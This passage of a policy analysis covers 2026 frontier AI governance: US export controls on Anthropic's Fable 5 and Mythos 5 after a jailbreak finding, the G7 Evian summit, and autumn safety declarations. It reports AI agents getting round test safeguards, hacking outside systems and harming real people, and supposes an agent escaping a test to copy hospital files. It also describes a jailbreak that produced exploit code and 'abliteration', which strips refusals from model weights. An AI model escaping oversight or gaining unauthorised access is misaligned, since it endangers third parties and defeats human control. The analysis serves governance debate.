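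A cautious company could try to follow the strictest rule everywhere by applying its framework to every model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, using the European list of risks and reporting every incident within 24 hours. This would solve most of the problem. But California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise made to satisfy EU regulators could also become enforceable in California if the company put it in the same document. That gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep separate documents, as OpenAI already does.

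Companies could realistically use one file of evidence for most of the testing, but it could not include a score from the classified American hacking test, which would have to stay secret. They would also still need several covering letters and a calendar of deadlines, because a report to one regulator does not count as a report to another. Even California's rule for accepting equivalent reports covers only federal rules, not European ones. OpenAI seems to recognise this gap, because it calls for common standards that would let an audit in one jurisdiction count in another.

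### Cost, sovereignty and enforcement

The American case against this variety is partly about cost. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would divert resources from safety, especially at small companies. The current frontier laws are weak evidence of a burden on small companies, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a published framework in California or New York, and one that has not trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has no duties under either law. The argument is stronger for the future, because fifty states with slightly different definitions of an incident would create a lot of legal work without making any model safer.

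Many European businesses share the concern about cost. In July 2025, Airbus and Mistral were among more than 40 European companies that asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which suggests it accepted some of their argument.

The administration also says that because the most capable models affect national security, neither California nor a foreign regulator should determine how American companies build them. Lehane adds that states lack the classified information and technical staff to review these models properly. That is a good reason to leave secret tests to the federal government, but a weaker objection to the existing state laws, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has state officials test models or approve their release.

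Every country sets conditions for products on its own market, and American companies are free not to sell in the EU. In practice, the European market is too large for most of them to ignore, so the EU influences how they work at home. American officials can reasonably complain about this, but American decisions affect Europeans too, since they depend on models whose safety is largely decided in California.

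Europeans who favour enforceable duties can point out that many signatories of the voluntary Seoul commitments still had no published framework in late 2025, and that the leading developers have loosened some of their promises. California's legislators also concluded, in SB 53, that reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also protects careful companies, because their competitors have to meet it too.

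There is little evidence so far of how well the European duties work. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and it relies heavily on information from the companies it regulates. Strict rules can also leave Europeans with fewer products. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, though that dispute was more about privacy law than safety.

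### Can governments learn from their differences?

Different rules might be useful if governments copied what worked, and the American states offer some evidence for this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom, when signing the bill, presented it as a blueprint for others while there was no federal framework. New York adopted most of it and shortened the reporting deadline. Illinois legislators then added independent audits, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft combined audits with a licensing system for auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", but wants it to end once Congress has adopted the results.

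Legislators are learning from each other only in a limited sense, because they have been copying each other's texts before anyone could know which provisions worked. Nobody yet knows whether New York's 72-hour deadline will produce better incident reports than California's 15-day deadline, or only hastier ones. Finding out would require comparing what companies told each regulator about the same incidents, and how quickly each regulator was able to act.

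The differences between the laws make such a comparison possible, but the confidentiality rules make it difficult. Californian officials can publish only anonymised totals, and the AI Office has to protect trade secrets. South Korea, Japan and Britain may receive no report at all. The regulators could start simply, for example by agreeing on a common list of incident types and publishing how many of each they receive, which would not require changing a deadline or a compute threshold. The counts would show whether the stolen-weights problem is just a drafting oddity or regularly leaves American states uninformed.

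## The June 2026 limits on access to American models

Common rules and joint tests are of little use to an ally that cannot access the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. The controls lasted 18 days. They began three days before a G7 summit in France, where leaders discussed how allies could regain access.

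### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations search their own systems for flaws before attackers find them. About 200 members had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to SC Media. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU had also negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

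Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence to supply either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement covered a British official in London, a French engineer living in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

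Americans could in principle have kept their access. But according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and only about 90 minutes to comply, so it cut everyone off that night.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for products that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. It had also never applied the military-intelligence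 rule to all foreigners in all countries, so close allies came under a provision meant for adversaries.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The bypass behind the order

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration said that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had not taken them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

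Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, for this technique, the order denied foreigners only what they could get from a Chinese company.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge, though, and its tests covered only one technique. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Even a small weakness in those safeguards was therefore a good reason to look for a more serious one.

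On the day of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AISI, wrote that the institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable, according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Three days later, Anthropic said that no tester had found one. Both statements could be true, but Davies's was less reassuring. It is unclear whether the British result contributed to the order, which then barred British testers along with all other foreigners.

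The dispute was hard to settle because companies and governments had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
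- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures. It might score higher on the third, because it essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's outline covers how quickly a company should respond to the worst cases, but not what score would justify a government withdrawing a model, so two governments could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether they justify withdrawal.

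### Access returns in stages

Cybersecurity specialists objected within days. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) described an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, with signatories from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. More than 100 American and allied experts signed within a week.

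On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos. Fable remained restricted, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for users the government had approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

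He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company did not mention any foreign institute checking the new filter. It promised the US government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing, but it announced no equivalent promises to allied governments.

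### Testing, defence and ordinary business

Lutnick's first letter treated all foreign use alike. Allies want access for at least three purposes, and they lost and regained access for each on different terms.

| | Testing | Cyber defence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | To find and fix flaws in the user's own systems | To do ordinary work, such as writing software |
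| What users need | Early access and permission to attack the safeguards | A model that will do security work, without interruptions | The public version |
| Before 12 June | AISI and American bodies had tested Fable's safeguards | Glasswing members in several countries had Mythos | Anyone could buy access to Fable |
| 12 to 25 June | Foreign testers needed a licence | Nobody had Mythos | Nobody had Fable |
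| 26 to 30 June | Foreign testers still needed a licence | Approved American organisations had Mythos | Nobody had Fable |
| From 1 July | Anthropic could again admit foreign testers | Anthropic was still discussing foreign members' access with the government | Fable was back worldwide |

Testing matters most for shared safety work. Suppose Japan's AI institute had obtained Amazon's report and wanted to know who was right about it. The institute could have given the same code to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and confirmed that it found the flaws. But without access to Fable, it could not have checked whether Fable found more of them, wrote better attacks or refused once the new filter was in place. It would have had to rely on the claims of either the company, which had a product to sell, or the government, which had not published its evidence.

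An institute that has not tested a model can also tell its country's hospitals and banks less about the attacks they should prepare for. Those organisations need access for defence as well, since a power grid operator who knows that a model can find flaws in the grid's software still does not know where the flaws are. Delay is harmful because attackers can keep using other tools in the meantime.

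The limits also caused commercial harm, which was serious for some firms. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. Such a firm could switch to another model, since the order did not affect Anthropic's older ones, but an institute that wants to know whether Fable is safe cannot test a different model instead.

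### The Evian summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States.

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with eleven AI executives. Among them were Mistral's Arthur Mensch, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, along with the heads of smaller companies from Canada, Germany, Japan and India. The lunch lasted more than two hours, but the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on", Mensch said in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). People in the room said the participants found it easier to agree on the need to stay ahead of China.

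Altman proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of models' abilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Hassabis also wanted a standards body, but one led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he used to chair, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

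Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. This would give allies a strong reason to take part, but it would also give Washington a great deal of influence over what they agreed to. Mensch of Mistral warned that whoever owns and enforces the standards can become "unassailable" in other countries. He has a commercial reason to worry, since Mistral competes with the American developers, but the previous five days had shown how dependent the allies already were on American models.

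President Emmanuel Macron, the host, was more direct after the lunch. In Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026), he said it was "a good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but that their response was also "a bad thing" and "in some regards strictly nationalist". He also said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took a softer line, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and saying it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models.

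Little of this reached the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks, including those for the financial system. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph does not mention access to models, AI institutes or common tests. The leaders call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" in a separate passage about energy and trade. Macron said the G7 would create a platform for democracies to define standards, and left the details to a ministerial meeting planned for September.

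### Security against reliability

The main argument for the order is the need for speed. A government that learns of a way round a powerful model's safeguards may have to act before it knows how serious the problem is. If a hostile intelligence service had found the same technique, it could have used the model while the government consulted allies. The risk would have remained even if allied countries had kept their access, because a Russian or Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Germany or Canada. Mayer Brown questions the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the fear of misuse by foreign intelligence services.

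Nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. Under the order, an American criminal could legally have used Fable, while a British government tester could not. Lutnick's second letter suggests he had a better option. Within two weeks, his department had approved more than 100 organisations by name, including their foreign staff, and it could have put allied AI institutes on the same list. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting those institutes out does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to deal with one.

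The allies objected to the suddenness of the limits as much as to the limits themselves. The lawyer Fiona Phillips told SC Media UK that controls on advanced chips generally come with known rules that companies can plan around. In June, foreign users got no warning. An institute that could lose access to a model within 90 minutes cannot promise its partners that it will finish a test, and a power company would be unwise to make such a model a central part of its defences.

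Allies also have an incentive to seek alternatives to American models. The German Marshall Fund thinks the episode gave Brussels a new reason to pursue technological independence, though it considers full independence unachievable. It also reports that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists survived because of years of joint operations. A British paper from the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Washington would probably resist a guarantee that limited what it could do in an emergency. A promise to exempt a few named institutes from any future order would restrict it much less, and would let allied testers keep working when their findings were most useful.

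### What became of the "trusted partners"

The leaders had discussed a broader compromise at Evian. Three diplomatic sources told Rose and colleagues about a plan to give selected "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced models from American companies such as Anthropic. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Several delegations raised the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on the security concerns.

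As reported, the plan covered defence but not testing before release, publishing the findings or giving notice before a withdrawal. It might therefore have helped a French electricity company a great deal without helping the French AI institute at all.

Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on access within weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his second letter, but the partners were all American. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and told the government who they were. In Washington, the phrase had come to mean customers the government knew about or had approved, whether or not they were allies.

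The end of the controls on 30 June removed the most urgent reason for a scheme. *Évian 2026* (2026), a study by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, reports that the G7 summit in Evian had created no formal arrangements on AI. In mid-July, Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) still called the scheme a "reported" initiative.

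By September, the talks had not secured dependable access for AISI or ENISA, two of the most obvious candidates. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had it, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

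Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the British case "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". One missed test is weak evidence for such a firm forecast, especially as AISI had tested Fable's safeguards only three months earlier. But the June controls were no longer in force when Mythos 5.1 came out, so even if Washington had promised not to repeat them, AISI would still have needed Anthropic's agreement to get the model.

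## The autumn 2026 declarations and the American accord

After the June controls, allied governments worried about losing access to American models. By September, they also had to worry about models that got past the limits of their tests and into other people's computers. Leaders and companies signed three documents that autumn on keeping frontier AI under control: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November.

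### The incidents behind the documents

The Call says that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It names no cases, but some were already public. In August, Britain's AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people and organisations, and OpenAI had slowed some of its work partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face.

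*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In the British case, the harm came from a test meant to measure danger. A rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered that test.

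### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The first signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Norway and Finland head the list, which also includes Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on it. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

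The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want the UN's members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Canada has separately proposed an international board.

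The leaders ask companies to make tests mandatory in their own protocols, but do not promise to pass laws requiring them. The request about thresholds is more ambitious, because companies currently set their own. Governments would have to agree on a common threshold before they could agree when to meet, and they had failed to agree on one after the Seoul summit.

There is no enforcement, and the leaders only "call for" these steps, so a leader who did nothing would not be breaking a promise. The leaders also have limited influence over the companies they most want to change. None of the 20 countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a close rival, and the United States did not sign. The European Commission is in the strongest position, because it can already fine developers under the AI Act.

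### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Eight days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a much shorter agreement with President Trump. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the meeting brought together rivals such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so the accord's title does not mean it covers only machines smarter than people.

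In the one-page accord, the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", which according to Basu include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also mentions internal monitoring. Basu describes no duty to report incidents and no government duties, only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

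Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. In practice, a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House, but not a fine. One possible exception is that California could fine a large developer for breaking the four layers if the developer had copied them into its published safety framework.

The accord addresses a weakness, since SaferAI found that typical company frameworks were furthest behind best practice on governance. But it is a single page long, which leaves little room to define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor may see or who reads the result.

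The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The choice of Clayton fits the June executive order, which gave the director of the National Security Agency a central role. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they may find the task force easier to work with than France or Germany would.

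### Who signed in Paris

President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The French presidency calls the resulting text the Paris Call, while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration.

Early reports of who signed are out of date. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, with a note that the list was still changing. The next day's list, in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

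- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are new on the Dutch list. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is only on the Canadian list. Canada also names four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

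The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not. The word is in the preamble, so it creates no duty. Canada may have published an earlier draft.

Britain signed the new text after refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. It had complained that the Paris statement was vague and didn't address national security enough. The new text addresses much of that complaint because it is more specific and focuses on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.

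### Which promises in the Paris text are firm

The signatories "commit" or "agree" to some things and merely "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Subject | Who promises, and the wording | Firm? |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" it | Yes, but with no deadline |
| Evaluation findings | All "agree to publish" those that are not sensitive, in a standard format | Yes, but nobody has defined "sensitive" |
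| A public shared repository | All agree to create it; it "could" hold test protocols, tools and results | Yes for the repository, no for its contents |
| Safety standards | All "commit to ensure strict compliance" with those that national authorities set or recognise | Yes, where such standards exist |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers "commit to disclose" them | Yes |
| Independent evaluation of models | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Partly |
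| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers "commit to implement" them | Yes, for operations they control |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers "commit to offer" them | Yes |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers "recognize the need" for clear laws | No |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers "acknowledge the risk" | No |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements | No |
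| A new mechanism for cooperating on incidents | All see value in "exploring whether" it would help | No |

The central promise is the common framework, which would build on existing frameworks and be backed by common technical standards and test methods. The signatories recognise that the International Network could help make results more comparable. The Network's July guidance would be a natural starting point, despite its narrow scope. Like that guidance, the Paris text includes no capability thresholds, so the signatories would still have to decide which result should delay a release.

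Publication in a standard format could be more useful in the short term, particularly if the companies take part. The promise covers "our evaluations", and the text's "we" includes the developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic reported the baseline, number of volunteers and success rates of their biology trials in the same way, outsiders could compare their models directly.

The exemption for sensitive findings could easily cover the most important results. If a British test found that a new model helped novices plan how to grow a dangerous organism, AISI could publish its general method and withhold the scores, as it did with its biology results on Claude, without breaking its promise. The shared repository will probably gain tests for fraud or faulty code faster than tests for biological weapons.

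The promise on outside testing has more qualifications than any other. Developers will support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Although Anthropic and the British government have both signed the Paris text, Anthropic could probably do the same with another model without clearly breaking its promise.

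### Shutdown switches and alerts

The developers promise to have ways to shut down their models "during training and internal use", not only after release. Most large developers can presumably stop their own servers already. It may be harder to notice in time that an agent has gone wrong, and to reach any copies or programs it has left on other people's machines.

The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which limits its effect on open-weight models. If a customer has downloaded a model from Mistral, for example, Mistral cannot switch that copy off. The customer can also remove the model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which edits the model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The signatories want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research, but they do not say how.

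In the passage on alerts, all the parties say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems "essential". On the details, however, they only recognise the value of agreeing on types of incident and passing on information in time. They have not chosen a body to receive reports, set a deadline or decided whether they need a new mechanism.

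### How much the national authorities add

The effect of the declaration's commitment to "strict compliance" depends on each country's existing rules. A developer in France must already follow the AI Act, while one in Britain has few rules to comply with. Three of the best-known signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, come from the United States, which has no general AI statute and whose testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

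*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as too weak. The criticism is fair, since the declaration sets no shared risk limits and no penalty for companies that break their word. But nine governments with different laws and nine competing companies probably would not have agreed on risk limits that quickly. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, and they pressured companies to publish frameworks.

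There had been little visible follow-up by early December. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it will chair the group. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would reach nearly all the leading developers, but it would also be much harder to negotiate. Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models three weeks after the meeting, but its own policy already allowed such a pause, and there is no sign that the declaration prompted it.

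### The three documents compared

| | Call for Control | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Trump and six American companies | Nine countries and nine companies |
| Duties of governments | Requests to coordinate standards and widen access to expertise | None reported | Help build the common framework; protect whistleblowers |
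| Duties of companies | Requests for safety protocols that include mandatory tests | Four layers of controls and auditing | Disclose capabilities and known risks; build shutdown mechanisms |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | Outside evaluators | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Incident reporting | A request to share reports of serious incidents | None reported | Signatories recognise its value and may explore a new mechanism |
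| Enforcement | None | None | None of its own; national authorities oversee compliance with their standards |

Suppose an American company has signed both the accord and the Paris Declaration, and one of its agents escapes from an internal test and copies patient files from a Norwegian hospital. Under the accord, the company's own controls ought to catch the problem, and its auditors and board could ask what went wrong. Under the Paris Declaration, the company should also be able to shut the agent down.

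However, Norway might not be told. Its prime minister signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, and so has asked for shared reporting and recognised its value. The company has recognised its value too. If it told nobody for three months, it would be acting against the spirit of the Paris text but would not be breaking a definite promise. The EU's code of practice is much clearer, giving companies days to report a serious incident.

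### Why Washington stayed out of the Paris text

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, according to Stanciuc, but the United States did not sign. Trump's public statements that autumn suggest why.

On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Around the start of October, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His tone had softened by early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, ten days after the Paris meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

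These statements are fairly consistent if Trump's main objection is to governments imposing the guardrails. He praised "tremendous self-policing" by the six companies. The Paris signatories announced a consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and put developers under the oversight of national authorities. An American president who opposes robust regulation could hardly sign that, even though the declaration has no penalties. His administration had been willing to sign the largely voluntary New Delhi declaration in February.

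Competition with China probably mattered as well. China did not sign in Paris either, which may have made the declaration less attractive to Trump, since it could restrain American companies without restraining their Chinese rivals. Supporters of the Paris text can answer that many of its requirements, such as a working shutdown switch, would do little to reduce an American developer's lead.

### What Washington did sign

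Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a different declaration as part of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), drawing on a State Department release, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

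The coalition's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, already linked "trustworthy systems" to the members' security and prosperity. In San Francisco, the ten governments went further and agreed on a common way to identify the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure they need to protect. Sensitive technology includes software and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The governments also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both.

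This overlaps with the safety frameworks on preventing theft, because the weights of a frontier model would seem to count as sensitive technology and most developers' frameworks include measures to protect against theft. Otherwise, the San Francisco signatories are concerned with threats to the AI industry from rivals, while those in Paris are mainly concerned with the harm AI models might do to the public. The State Department's account mentions no testing of models for dangerous abilities and no reporting of failures by developers.

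The signatories also proposed five working groups. One, on "SI security and resilience", could take up some safety questions. Another, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", might push members towards lighter rules. That would continue the administration's approach in June, when it launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity that favoured growth over restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Germany and the Netherlands joined the coalition on 25 June, at the meeting where the declaration was launched, while the US government was still barring their citizens from Anthropic's newest models.

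The ten members of the International Network divided in an unexpected way over the autumn's three international texts.

| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
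| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |

No member was on all three lists. Only South Korea and the United States were on neither safety list, and South Korea already has a binding law on frontier models. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of opposition, especially since the Call and the Paris Declaration both remained open to new signatories. Japan and Britain evidently saw no contradiction between protecting supply chains with Washington and promising common safety tests with Paris. They could face a harder choice if the Pax Silica policy group recommends lighter rules than the Paris framework requires.

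### Google, Meta and the Dumfries House Principles

Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not on the Dutch list. Meta's absence is the least surprising, since it also refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Google's is harder to explain, because it signed the Seoul commitments and the European code, which is more demanding than the Paris text. Without Google, a common evaluation framework would leave out one of the three leading American developers. Google would still have to meet its obligations under the AI Act, but it has not promised to publish its findings in the Paris format.

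Google's AI laboratory did take part in a British initiative with much looser terms. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published the outcome, which Constantin (2026) describes in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* as ten principles. Their subjects include human accountability, "prudence at the frontier", the environment, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens.

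The principles are ethical guidance. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that people might judge their choices against them, and that they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system". The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose staff took part, but it does not call them signatories. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put them into practice, including by testing and monitoring systems and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

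## Proposals for an international board and mutual recognition of tests

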